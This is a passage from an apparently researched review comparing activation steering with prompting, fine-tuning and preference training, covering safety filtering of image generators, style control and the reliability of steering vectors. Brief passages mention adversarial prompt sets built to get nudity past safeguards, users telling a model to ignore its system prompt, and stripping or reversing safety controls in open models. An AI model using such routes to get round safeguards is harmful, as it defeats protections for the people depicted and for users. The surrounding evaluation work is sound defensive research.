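| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting ranked first overall, but it led only on the larger model, and LoReFT matched it on the smaller one. Larger models follow written instructions better, which directly helps prompting. The other methods gained little or nothing from the extra size.

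Wu and colleagues list LoReFT under fine-tuning, and on that count fine-tuning came second. Yet LoReFT leaves the weights alone. It trains a small function that rewrites part of a layer's activations h:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R picks out a few directions in the activations, and the trained W and b supply new values for them. Under the definition of steering used here, this is steering, and Ostermann and colleagues class it that way too. The ranking then reads rather differently, with one trained form of steering ahead of LoRA and the simple difference in means far behind both. (Other researchers dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders.)

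ReFT, the family of methods that includes LoReFT, did much worse in Apple's toxicity experiment, where it lowered DeepSeek-7B's MMLU score from 48 to 36. It had 32 sentences per set there, compared with 144 examples in AxBench, half of which showed exactly the kind of answer it should produce. Methods that train a richer function seem to need that extra guidance, so LinEAS, which uses two numbers per neuron, has an edge without it. AxBench didn't include LinEAS or Lin-AcT, so its results don't show how they would rank.

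AxBench also tests whether a model can produce particular content, such as a bridge in a recipe, rather than whether it can avoid unsafe content. Suppression should be easier, because a model that has to avoid insults can still write anything else. But unlike TET, AxBench has no prompts written to defeat the control, and a system prompt that reliably adds a bridge might fail as soon as a user tells the model to ignore it.

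Even for inserting concepts, prompting doesn't always work better than steering. Rodríguez and colleagues had Gemma2-2B continue "Once upon a time" with two concepts from a list that included elephants, football and fishing. Prompting for both concepts worked 17% of the time, and combining two separately fitted LinEAS maps worked 19% of the time. The difference is slight and both rates are low. The model was also apparently a base model again, and prompts work least well on base models.

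The closest thing to an update for larger instruction-following models is RePS, the AxBench group's newer method for training steering. It narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters but did not close it.

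## Whether steering keeps unsafe images out

On the harder text prompts, safety training removed more toxic output than steering did. Researchers who steer image models usually compare their results with two methods from 2023: Safe Latent Diffusion, which works during sampling, and Erased Stable Diffusion, which changes the weights. For images, steering can therefore be compared with newer safety training only indirectly, by measuring both against these two methods.

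### Guidance away from unsafe concepts

Many image generators already use sampling guidance to follow the prompt. At each denoising step the network estimates the noise twice, with the prompt (ε_p) and without it (ε_∅), and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor s, often about 7.5. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, adds a third estimate, ε_u, for a text that lists unsafe concepts such as nudity and violence:

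$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\varnothing + s\,\big[(\varepsilon_p - \varepsilon_\varnothing) - \mu\,(\varepsilon_u - \varepsilon_\varnothing)\big]$$

The added term, weighted by μ, pushes the image away from the unsafe text. Suppose that for one element of the image the estimates are 0 without a prompt, 0.4 with the user's prompt and 0.5 with the unsafe text. Ordinary guidance gives 7.5 × 0.4 = 3. With μ at 0.6, the result is 7.5 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.75. The program sets μ separately for each element, using zero where the prompt isn't leading towards the unsafe concept. The method needs no training, but the network runs three times per step instead of two.

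Schramowski and colleagues also published I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for image generators. The prompts cover seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, and many lead to unsafe images without naming anything unsafe. Researchers usually check the resulting images with two classifiers, NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which flags a wider range of disturbing content.

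Newer models still do badly on this test. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe rates of 31% for Flux1-Schnell and 38% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image, both without added control.

### Erasure and safety training

Concept erasure changes an image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Rohit Gandikota and colleagues, trains the network to make a pushed-away estimate by itself. A frozen copy of the model supplies the training target for a concept c:

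$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\to\;\varepsilon_\varnothing-\eta\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here η sets how far the target lies from the concept. The method steers away from the concept in a similar way to Safe Latent Diffusion, but after training it needs no extra computation during sampling. The developer also doesn't need a collection of unsafe pictures.

Erasure works best for a short list of concepts. ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion both collapsed when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, tried to remove 723 harmful concepts at once. Their own method, first called SafetyDPO, uses preference training. They reasoned that safety depends on the whole scene, since a knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a picture of someone threatening a victim.

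For each concept, a language model writes an unsafe prompt and then a safe version with as few changes as possible. The image model generates a picture from each. Training applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to both prompts, with the safe picture as the winner and the unsafe one as the loser. Training on the unsafe prompt teaches the model to leave out the harmful part of the scene, while training on the safe prompt teaches it to keep following ordinary requests. On the researchers' own test prompts, 7% of pictures were unsafe with this method, compared with 21% when they used a plain black image as the winner instead of the matched safe picture.

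They trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories, which took about two hours each for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and merged them into one. On I2P, the merged LoRA cut the rate of unsafe images from 36% to 11%. (The paper's text says 8%, but its table gives that figure for the larger model SDXL, whose rate without training was 31%.) Safe Latent Diffusion reached 19% and ESD 25%, but they were given only the seven category names because they couldn't handle the full list.

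Image quality fell slightly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score for ordinary captions went from 33.5 to 32.3. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, went from 69.8 to 71.0. FID measures how far one set of images lies from another, usually real photographs, so lower is better. A recognition network turns each image into a vector of features, and FID compares the means m and covariances Σ of the two sets:

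$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

It depends on the number of images and the reference set, so FIDs from different papers aren't comparable.

Oddly, the LoRA trained only on hate prompts reduced unsafe pictures from sexual prompts to 11%, while the LoRA trained on sexual prompts reduced them only to 16%. Training seems to have taught the model something broader than a list of concepts. The method may not suit every generator, though. *VCE* (2025) reports that applying DPO directly can make fine-tuning unstable for models that produce a picture token by token, as a language model writes text.

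### CASteer removes a concept where it appears

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the denoising network. It generates images from 210 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention nudity. The difference in mean activations between the two sets gives one steering vector for each layer and denoising step.

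The program then treats each patch of the picture separately. For a patch with activations h and a steering vector s of length 1, it computes

$$h' = h-\beta\,\max(\langle s,h\rangle,0)\,s$$

The product ⟨s, h⟩ estimates how much of the concept the patch contains. If s is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), the product is 3. A strength β of 1 removes the concept and gives (0, 4), while the researchers' choice of 2 gives the mirror image, (−3, 4). CASteer is a form of conditional steering because it changes a patch only when the product is positive. A patch with activations (−2, 4) has a negative product, so it stays the same. Without the maximum in the formula, a strength of 2 would turn it into (2, 4), adding some of the concept that the program is supposed to remove.

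The researchers ran the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, using the I2P prompts. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet found, along with image quality on 30,000 ordinary captions. "Intimate parts" is the total for female breasts, genitals and buttocks.

| Method | Where it acts | All body parts | Intimate parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 646 | 258 | 31.3 | 14.0 |
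| Safe Latent Diffusion | sampling | 212 | 46 | 30.9 | 16.3 |
| ESD | weights | 121 | 25 | 30.2 | 15.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | weights | 23 | 2 | 28.1 | 17.2 |
| CASteer | activations | 7 | 7 | 31.1 | 13.0 |

CASteer has the fewest total detections and almost no loss of image quality. But 60% of the original 646 detections were feet, bellies, armpits and male chests. AdvUnlearn did slightly better on intimate parts, which matter more for most safety rules. It trains the weights against prompts designed to defeat it, and it damaged ordinary pictures much more than CASteer did.

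Violence was harder to remove. CASteer reduced the share of violent prompts that produced an inappropriate image from 46.3% to 27.8%, and the share across all seven categories from 48.9% to 25.6%. Safe Latent Diffusion beat CASteer on hate and harassment. For this test, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged seven steering vectors, one per category, which may have weakened each of them.

ESD cut unsafe images on I2P by about a third in both the CASteer and AlignGuard papers, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. CASteer cut them by 48% and AlignGuard by 69%, which suggests that preference training works better than steering against a broad mix of harms. The evidence is weak because the two papers used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and their results for Safe Latent Diffusion differ a lot (47% and 31%). For nudity alone, steering looks at least as good as most methods that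 change the model's weights.

### MidSteer turns violence into peace

A developer may prefer to replace an unsafe concept with a harmless one. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, published in May, look for the best affine map for this purpose, meaning one that multiplies the activations by a matrix A and adds a constant b:

$$\min_{A,b}\;\mathbb{E}\|AX+b-X\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(AX+b,\,Z_1)=\mathrm{Cov}(X,\,Z_2)$$

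X stands for the activations. Z₁ is 1 for violent examples and 0 for all others, and Z₂ does the same for peaceful ones. Under the constraint, violence has the same linear relationship with the new activations that peace had with the original ones. The minimum is the map that meets this constraint while changing the activations least. If Z₂ is the same for every example, the right-hand side is zero and the map erases violence.

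The solution is easiest to read when the activations have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations. With a for Cov(X, Z₁), p for Cov(X, Z₂) and β for the strength, it is

$$A = I+\beta\,\frac{(p-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

and b is zero. At a strength of 1, the violence direction a becomes the peace direction p. Any direction at right angles to a stays as it was, so if p is one of them, peaceful pictures aren't affected. A mirror image like CASteer's swaps the two concepts in both directions. When the researchers used it to turn horses into motorcycles on SDXL, it also turned motorcycles into horses. The match between motorcycle prompts and their pictures fell from 70.7 to 52.9, while with MidSteer it stayed at 70.7.

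The directions for related concepts are rarely at right angles. Suppose the violence direction a has length 1 and anger has the direction 0.6a + 0.8u, where u is unrelated to violence or peace. At a strength of 1, the map turns anger into 0.6p + 0.8u, where p is the peace direction. At a strength of 5, it turns anger into 3p − 2.4a + 0.8u, so the peace term outweighs the 0.8u that is specific to anger.

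The researchers measured the same tendency on SDXL. The scores are CLIP similarities between the pictures and a word. FID here compares steered pictures with unsteered ones, so a higher FID means more change.

| Strength | Violence prompts: "violence" | Violence prompts: "peace" | Anger prompts: "anger" | Anger prompts: "peace" | Anger prompts: FID | Nature prompts: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
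| 0 | 61.1 | 48.0 | not given | 48.8 | – | – |
| 1 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 60.6 | 49.9 | 55.7 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 59.7 | 51.1 | 83.2 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 67.9 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 118.3 | 39.6 |
| 4 | 52.7 | 72.1 | 56.7 | 54.7 | 147.1 | 45.5 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 73.5 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 168.1 | 50.4 |

The violence score stops falling at a strength of 2, where it is close to the 48.8 that unsteered nature pictures get, so there is little violence left to remove. Higher strengths only make the pictures more peaceful, and they keep changing the angry pictures. At a strength of 5, pictures from prompts that describe anger match the word "peace" better than "anger". On SANA, another image model, the angry pictures changed even more, with an FID of 187, but they still matched "anger" as well as before.

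A deployer can't tell from similarity scores how many pictures would be unsafe. In the paper's summary table, violence falls from 99.6 to 6.0, but that scale doesn't match the detailed scores. MidSteer needs more data than most steering methods. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples per concept, plus 50,000 general ones that a developer has to process only once per model.

### Steering Fields recompute the push at every step

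A constant vector may also suit some stages of generation better than others, because the picture is mostly noise at first and nearly finished at the end. *Steering Fields* (Facchiano, Lenssen and colleagues, September 2026) recomputes the push at every step. The method works on flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. In a flow model, the network predicts a velocity, which is how the noisy picture should change next.

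At each step the program gets three velocities for the current picture. One is for the user's prompt, one for an average of 50 prompts about clothed people, and one for an average of 50 about nude people. It then finds the velocity v that minimises

$$\|v-v_{\text{user}}\|^2+\mu\,\|v-v_{\text{clothed}}\|^2-\lambda\,\|v-v_{\text{nude}}\|^2$$

If the weights μ and λ are equal, the answer is

$$v^* = v_{\text{user}}+\mu\,(v_{\text{clothed}}-v_{\text{nude}})$$

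The difference in brackets is added like a steering vector, but it depends on the step and on the half-finished picture. The program changes very little in a patch of sky, where the "clothed" and "nude" velocities may be almost the same.

The method changes the network's output, not its intermediate activations, so it isn't activation steering in the usual sense, despite its name. Working on the output makes it a more flexible successor to Safe Latent Diffusion.

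Facchiano and colleagues tested it on two sets of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards, Ring-A-Bell (79 prompts) and P4D (151 prompts). The table gives the share of pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity, and the FID between controlled and uncontrolled pictures for 1,000 ordinary captions.

| Model | Control | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX1 | none | 70.7% | 55.7% | – |
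| FLUX1 | ESD | 41.9% | 31.0% | 47.6 |
| FLUX1 | Steering Fields | 37.3% | 24.4% | 34.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | none | 47.3% | 44.3% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Steering Fields | 29.0% | 23.4% | 46.4 |

CLIP scores for the ordinary captions didn't change on either model. But 23% to 37% of the images from these adversarial prompts still showed nudity, which is far too many for a safeguard used alone. The lead over ESD on Ring-A-Bell is also small, and the confidence intervals barely overlap. The weights μ and λ need manual tuning, and computing the extra velocities slows generation.

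### Moving a safety direction between models

All these methods need some unsafe material, even if only text, for each model they protect. In June 2026, Poppi and colleagues asked whether a developer could find a safety direction once in a language model and then transfer it to image models.

The safety direction is the average difference between a language model's last-layer activations on safe and unsafe prompts, computed from 1,000 pairs. A second step maps this direction into the activation space of the image model's text encoder. The map was fitted on the activations that 27,000 harmless texts produced in both models. The converted direction is then rescaled, multiplied by a steering strength, and added to the encoder's output for every prompt.

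The results below use Llama 3.1 as the language model. A "rotation" map can only rotate or reflect the activations, while a "regression" map can also stretch them. Each cell gives the unsafe rate on I2P, then the CLIP score and FID on ordinary captions.

| Control | Flux1-Schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% / 31.9 / 29 | 38.4% / 33.2 / 32 | 30.4% / 31.9 / 32 |
| Random vector | 28.1% / 31.3 / 32 | 22.2% / 27.9 / 42 | 17.1% / 27.4 / 46 |
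| Direction found in the same model | 8.5% / 30.6 / 35 | 16.3% / 31.8 / 35 | 9.1% / 28.8 / 42 |
| Moved by regression | 11.0% / 30.6 / 36 | 17.1% / 31.9 / 34 | 10.5% / 28.7 / 42 |
| Moved by rotation | 3.8% / 30.8 / 34 | 8.7% / 29.7 / 43 | 0.2% / 24.9 / 74 |

The direction still works after it is transferred to the image model. With the regression map, it works almost as well as a direction found in the image model itself, and finding one there would require unsafe prompts for each new model.

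The random vector is an important check, and few papers on image steering include one. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, pushing the text encoder in a random direction removed more than 40% of the unsafe pictures, apparently because the pictures followed their prompts less closely. The 0.2% result on Z-Image-Turbo is probably due largely to the same damage, given its FID of 74. The regression map is more convincing because it beats the random vector on both safety and image quality in both models.

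Steering the text encoder may also miss what an input photograph adds, because it changes only how the model processes words. The Grok users supplied a photograph of a real person along with a few words. The safety tests of the other methods also start from text, so they don't measure how well those methods would have prevented that abuse.

### Who can switch it off

Users can't remove a control that runs on a company's own servers, but anyone who downloads an open model controls the code around it. Safe Latent Diffusion, Steering Fields and CASteer in its most effective form depend on that code, and removing it restores the original model. Erasing a concept or merging a safety LoRA changes the weights themselves, so every copy of the model includes the change. Liu and colleagues recommend merging for open releases because it makes the safety training hard to reverse. The difference between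 changing the code and changing the weights may also matter under the EU's ban, which covers output that users can get without significant technical modification. Deleting a few lines of code might not count as significant.

Steering can also be stored in the model file, but only in a simpler form. A developer can multiply MidSteer's matrix into the weights, or CASteer's if she drops the maximum and uses the same vector at every denoising step. The version of CASteer that left only seven detections can't be stored this way because it needs both the maximum and a separate vector for each step. With separate vectors but no maximum, CASteer left 12 detections.

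Changes to a model's weights aren't permanent, and researchers have recovered concepts from models that had supposedly lost them. A safer version also doesn't replace the copies of an earlier release that people have already downloaded.

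## Whether steering serves people exploring styles

A safeguard is weaker if it is easy to remove, but an illustrator trying out styles on a picture of a harbour needs to be able to remove them easily, because she will often want to return to an earlier version. She also wants to increase a style gradually while keeping the harbour recognisable, and sometimes to add a second style on top of the first.

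Users can easily return to the original picture after trying a style. If the program starts from the same random noise, setting the steering strength to zero reproduces that picture exactly. Restoring the prompt's old wording or turning a LoRA down to zero works just as well.

### One picture from zero to one

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, steered FLUX-Schnell, an open image model that needs only four denoising steps. One of their prompts describes a lady bent over with a red polka dot umbrella inside a brick building. At a steering strength of 0, the model produces its ordinary picture. As the strength rises towards 1, the picture gains neon tones if the target style is cyberpunk, or metallic textures if it is steampunk, while the scene stays largely recognisable.

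One picture is weak evidence, so the researchers also generated images for 512 captions at a range of strengths. They measured style by having CLIP choose between two labels, one that named the style and one that read "A picture of something". They measured content with CLIPScore. On average, the style measure rose with every increase in strength, while the content score fell steadily. The illustrator can therefore control how much style she adds, but she loses some of her subject as she adds more. The control may also be uneven, because most of the increase in style could still happen within a narrow range of strengths, such as between 0.5 and 0.6.

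The method borrows from PID controllers (proportional-integral-derivative), which engineers use to regulate machines. A heater that responds only to the current gap in temperature can settle a degree too cold, at the point where the heat it adds just balances the heat the room loses. A PID controller also responds to the gap that has built up over time and to how fast the gap is changing. In steering, the layers take the place of moments in time:

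$$v_\ell = a\,g_\ell + b\,(g_1+\dots+g_{\ell-1}) + c\,(g_\ell-g_{\ell-1})$$

Here g_ℓ is the gap between the average target and source activations at layer ℓ, v_ℓ is the steering vector, and a, b and c are constants. Suppose one neuron's gap is 4, 2 and 1 at three successive layers, and a, b and c are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. At the third layer the controller adds 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 2) + 0.05 × (1 − 2) = 1.55, while a plain mean shift would add 1.

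Nguyen and colleagues show that several simpler methods, including the mean-shift version of Activation Transport, amount to using only the controller's first term. With all three terms, pictures showed more of the style at strengths between 0.4 and 0.8 but matched their captions slightly less. The extra terms may just have the same effect as a higher strength, in which case the illustrator could get much the same picture by raising the strength of the simpler method. Plotting style against content for both methods would show whether the controller gives more style for the same match to the caption.

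The same kind of adjustable control can work on objects, including ones that still appear when the prompt says to leave them out. Rodríguez and colleagues removed a pink elephant by fitting Lin-AcT on prompts such as "a house and a tree with a pink elephant next to it" and on matching prompts without the elephant.

### Five styles from 32 captions each

Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS on five styles: anime, art nouveau, cyberpunk, sketch and watercolour. For each style, they used 32 captions that included it and 32 that did not. They ran the image model, DMD2, with a single denoising step, so steering acted on each picture only once. A model that takes dozens of steps may respond differently to the same steering strength.

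LinEAS scored 0.30 on style and Lin-AcT scored 0.29, measured as the raw cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the picture and the style prompt. The cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered pictures was about the same for both methods, so LinEAS's higher style score didn't seem to come with any greater loss of the subject.

The difference of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 73.1 degrees for Lin-AcT and 72.5 degrees for LinEAS. The researchers argue that it looks much larger. In further styles, including Salvador Dalí, robots and children's paintings, they found that Lin-AcT tended to reuse one palette per style, such as dark blue and purple for robots. Its children's paintings were blurry and shapeless, while those from LinEAS were crisp. The repeated palettes matter more than the scores, because a control that gives every picture in a style the same palette is a poor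 tool for exploring. However, these observations are the developers' own judgement of their own examples.

In a user study covering 20 prompts and 5 styles, ten people saw the original picture and versions steered by LinEAS, Lin-AcT and ITI-C. They picked the version that best combined prompt and style while staying faithful to the original. Across 1,000 choices, they picked LinEAS 63.3% of the time and the other two methods 24.4% and 12.4% of the time.

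Ten participants are enough to establish that LinEAS beat the other two methods on these pictures. Choosing at random would give each method a third, and LinEAS would have almost 57% even at the bottom of the reported spread of 6.6 points. The results can't show how illustrators in general would choose, because all 1,000 choices came from ten people. The question also combined three criteria, so participants could have made the same choice for different reasons, some caring mainly about style and others mainly about the original.

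More importantly, all three options were forms of steering. The study didn't include a picture made by adding "in watercolour" to the prompt or one from a LoRA trained on watercolours, so it can't show that steering is the best way to get a style. Participants also judged finished pictures rather than operating the dial themselves. An illustrator might accept a slightly worse watercolour if she could get the strength of style she wanted in three tries instead of fifteen. A study could measure that by giving people a target picture and counting their attempts to match it.

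### Two concepts at once

The best measurements of combined concepts come from the "Once upon a time" test on Gemma2-2B, in which LinEAS narrowly beat prompting. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted one map for each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), using 50 sentences per concept and 50 general ones. They then applied two maps in a row to each neuron, generated 200 texts per combination, and asked another language model which concepts appeared.

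| Method | One concept requested | Two requested, both present |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-AcT | 82% | 1.3% |
| LinEAS, no sparsity penalty | 73% | 16% |
| LinEAS, with sparsity penalty | slightly lower | 19% |
| Plain prompting | not given | 17% |

Lin-AcT was better than LinEAS at steering text toward a single concept, but almost useless at combining two. When the researchers combined fishing with elephants, only two of Lin-AcT's 200 texts contained both, and those two were barely English. LinEAS produced 25 that did, including a readable story about a fisherman who gives a thirsty pink baby elephant a drink of water.

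Maps interfere with each other because each was fitted without accounting for the others. Suppose that for one neuron the elephant map is 2z + 2 and the fishing map is 0.5z + 3. Applying the elephant map first gives 0.5(2z + 2) + 3, or z + 4, while applying the fishing map first gives 2(0.5z + 3) + 2, or z + 8. A value of 1 therefore becomes 5 or 9, although neither map alone would raise it above 4. A sparsity penalty helps because it leaves many neurons with the map 1·z + 0, which changes nothing and so lets the other map work as intended.

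Even so, 19% is a weak result. If each LinEAS map had kept its solo success rate of 73% and the two had worked independently, both concepts would have appeared in about 53% of the texts. A current chatbot could easily mention an elephant and a fishing rod in the same story. Rodríguez and colleagues call composition an open problem.

The test also combined subjects rather than styles, which may combine differently. Subjects such as an elephant and a fishing rod can appear in separate sentences, but styles such as watercolour and art nouveau must both apply to the whole picture. For now, illustrators are better off using steering to adjust one style at a time.

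The researchers fitted maps for 94 everyday concepts and found that related concepts had similar maps. These similarities agreed well with people's ratings of how related the words are. If this also holds for image styles, a program could help her find her way around by placing dials that do similar things next to each other.

### Concept Sliders put the dial in the weights

Image makers had a style dial before LinEAS. Rohit Gandikota, who also led the work on Erased Stable Diffusion, published Concept Sliders with colleagues in 2023. A slider is a LoRA that a developer trains to add an attribute, with a strength that the user sets while generating. For an attribute such as "more weathered", a frozen copy of the model supplies the training target:

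$$\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\to\;\varepsilon_c+\eta\,(\varepsilon_{+}-\varepsilon_{-})$$

Here ε_c is the frozen model's noise estimate for an ordinary prompt, and ε₊ and ε₋ are its estimates for prompts with more and less of the attribute. The slider learns to produce the shifted estimate without the extra words in the prompt. At a negative strength, it shifts the image the other way, towards a newer-looking boat. To preserve the subject, the program can leave the slider off for the first few denoising steps, which determine the picture's layout.

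Combining is simpler than with LinEAS, because two sliders just add their changes to the weights:

$$W'=W+\alpha_1B_1A_1+\alpha_2B_2A_2$$

The order makes no difference, and Gandikota and colleagues showed pictures with dozens of sliders active at once. These pictures can't be compared directly with the 19%, because they don't measure a success rate and adding the weights doesn't guarantee that the effects add up in the picture. But they weaken the claim that exploring styles requires steering the activations.

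Unlike maps fitted on captions, sliders can also learn from a handful of image pairs that show an attribute the user can't put into words. An illustrator who wants to control how strongly her own unpublished style appears would do better with a slider or an ordinary LoRA trained on her drawings.

Both approaches assume that the user knows what she is looking for. SliderSpace, which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2025, starts from a single prompt, finds the main directions in which the model's pictures for it vary, and trains a slider for each. This is closer to exploring in the everyday sense, because the user can come across a style she wouldn't have thought to name.

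### Writing in one person's manner

Users also explore styles in text, where researchers have compared steering with a wider range of other methods. In *Fleet Pilot*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that learns to imitate a person's writing from their earlier texts.

For each old text, FleetPilot runs the model twice over the same words, first with other texts by the same author in the prompt and then with texts by strangers. The difference in activations should mostly reflect what the author's context adds, because the text hasn't changed. FleetPilot stores two steering vectors for each text, taken from different points inside a layer. When a new request arrives, it looks up the old texts most similar to the request, averages their vectors and adds them during generation. It also puts some of the old texts in the prompt, so it combines steering with prompting.

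Du and colleagues tested it on 200 users per task, who had written news headlines or scientific abstracts. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. The last column uses only 5% of each user's past abstracts, about six on average.

| Method | Headlines | Abstracts | Abstracts, about six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.143 | 0.350 | – |
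| Old texts in the prompt, best setting | 0.167 | 0.377 | – |
| A LoRA for each user | 0.178 | 0.385 | 0.376 |
| Personalised reward model | 0.167 | 0.391 | 0.382 |
| Persona vectors (simpler steering) | 0.171 | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| FleetPilot | 0.182 | 0.399 | 0.392 |

FleetPilot scored highest in every column, and its scores dropped very little when it had only six examples. This supports the claim that steering can work well with little data. But the simpler steering method did nearly as well on abstracts, and with six examples it beat FleetPilot on a related measure, ROUGE-L.

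The gaps are also small in practice. If headlines have ten words, the lead over a LoRA for each user is one extra word shared with the original in about 27 headlines. Word overlap is a rough measure of style, since a headline can share no words with the original and still sound like its author, and no people judged the results.

The practical advantages are clearer. One user's vectors use less than 1 megabyte, compared with about 18 for that user's LoRA, and adding a new text to the collection requires no training. Steering slowed generation by about 15% for headlines and 6% for abstracts. For a service with millions of users whose tastes change, these differences may matter more than a slightly higher score.

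FleetPilot's developers set its two steering strengths, though, and the writer can't adjust them. The system also pulls each new text towards the writer's earlier work. That is useful for someone who wants consistent headlines, but a novelist who wants to try a colder, more clipped voice needs to move away from their earlier style.

### When the majority sets the style

Preference training usually learns a single ranking from many people's choices, and the mathematics can turn a mild majority into something close to unanimity. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer photographic pictures and 40% prefer watercolours, and the original model produces each half of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the photographic style gets a reward higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The ideal model under the training target multiplies the original odds by the exponential of this difference divided by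 β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With β at 0.1, the new odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1}=1.5^{10}\approx 58$$

to one, so about 98% of pictures would be photographic. With β at 1 the share would be 60%, the same as among the annotators. Real training usually stops short of the ideal, but it moves in this direction.

Preference training can reduce the variety of a model's output. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, who published a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling in 2025, measured how varied one language model family's creative writing was after successive stages of training. After preference training, the model kept only about a quarter of the base model's variety. They attributed part of the loss to annotators, who tend to prefer familiar text. Jie Liu and colleagues reported a similar effect in images in their 2025 work on a method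 called Flow-GRPO. When they trained a model on a preference score, different starting noise led to nearly identical images in one style, unless they added a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Much of the lost variety is still in the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, it recovered about two thirds of the original variety. Steering might also bring back styles that preference training has made rare, but the tests of LinEAS and the feedback controller didn't measure this.

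Defenders of preference training can also reply that it doesn't have to aim at an average, because developers can reward variety directly. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues did so in 2025 with Diverse Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer rare, good answers to common, poor ones. Their model's stories were about 75% more varied than those from standard training, at similar quality.

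Developers can also train a model for individual users. In a 2025 paper, Meihua Dang and colleagues trained an image model on many people's preferences, giving it information about whose preferences each comparison reflected. A new user needed to supply only about four comparisons, and judges preferred the personalised images to the original Stable Cascade model's 76% of the time. The model could also blend different preferences during generation, which comes close to an adjustable control for taste. It needed a large initial training run, but adding each new user took almost no further computation. The choice between this method and steering depends on whether a user can name the style she wants or only recognise it when she sees it.

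## Whether steering holds on new inputs and spares other behaviour

A company that steers its chatbot away from insults needs the steering to work on inputs nobody has tried and to leave the model's other behaviour alone, because the company never reads most of the answers. This matters less to an illustrator using a watercolour control, since she sees at once when it has spoiled a picture and can undo it.

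### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) on two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The tests used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's attitudes and personality. Most sets had 1,000 questions, and 40% of these were used to build the steering vector, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the results.

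For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that shows the trait and subtracted its score for the other answer. They measured this difference at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the results. The vector works on a question if the slope is positive and has the opposite effect if the slope is negative. If three questions have slopes of 2, 1 and −1.5, the average is 0.5, so the vector appears to work even though it has the opposite effect on the third question.

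The slopes varied widely within every set. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Part of the variation came from the test format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer had the label A, others when it had the label B, and many worked better for "Yes" than for "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the training examples, so further balancing wouldn't have helped. These label preferences explained much of the variation in some sets but very little in others. Ordinary conversation has no answer labels, so this problem may disappear there, or some other accidental feature of the text may have a similar effect.

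The researchers also fitted vectors under one prompt and used them under another, such as one telling the model to show less of the trait. Vectors that worked under the first prompt mostly still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for safety, because a safeguard matters most when a prompt has changed how the model behaves.

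### Two checks before steering

A developer may be able to tell in advance which behaviours will be hard to steer reliably. In the Tübingen master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions of the same kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found two properties of the training activations that predict reliable steering.

Whether a steering vector works on new inputs depends partly on how well the examples used to build it agree. CAA averages the differences between paired examples. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.32. The second vector is less likely to work on a new input because the differences behind it point in mostly opposite directions.

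The other is separation. The program projects every example onto the steering vector, which gives one number per example, and compares the two groups. A common measure is the discriminability index,

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+-\mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group. With means of 6 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 4, d′ is 1. If the values follow bell curves, about 31% of the examples then lie on the wrong side of the midpoint.

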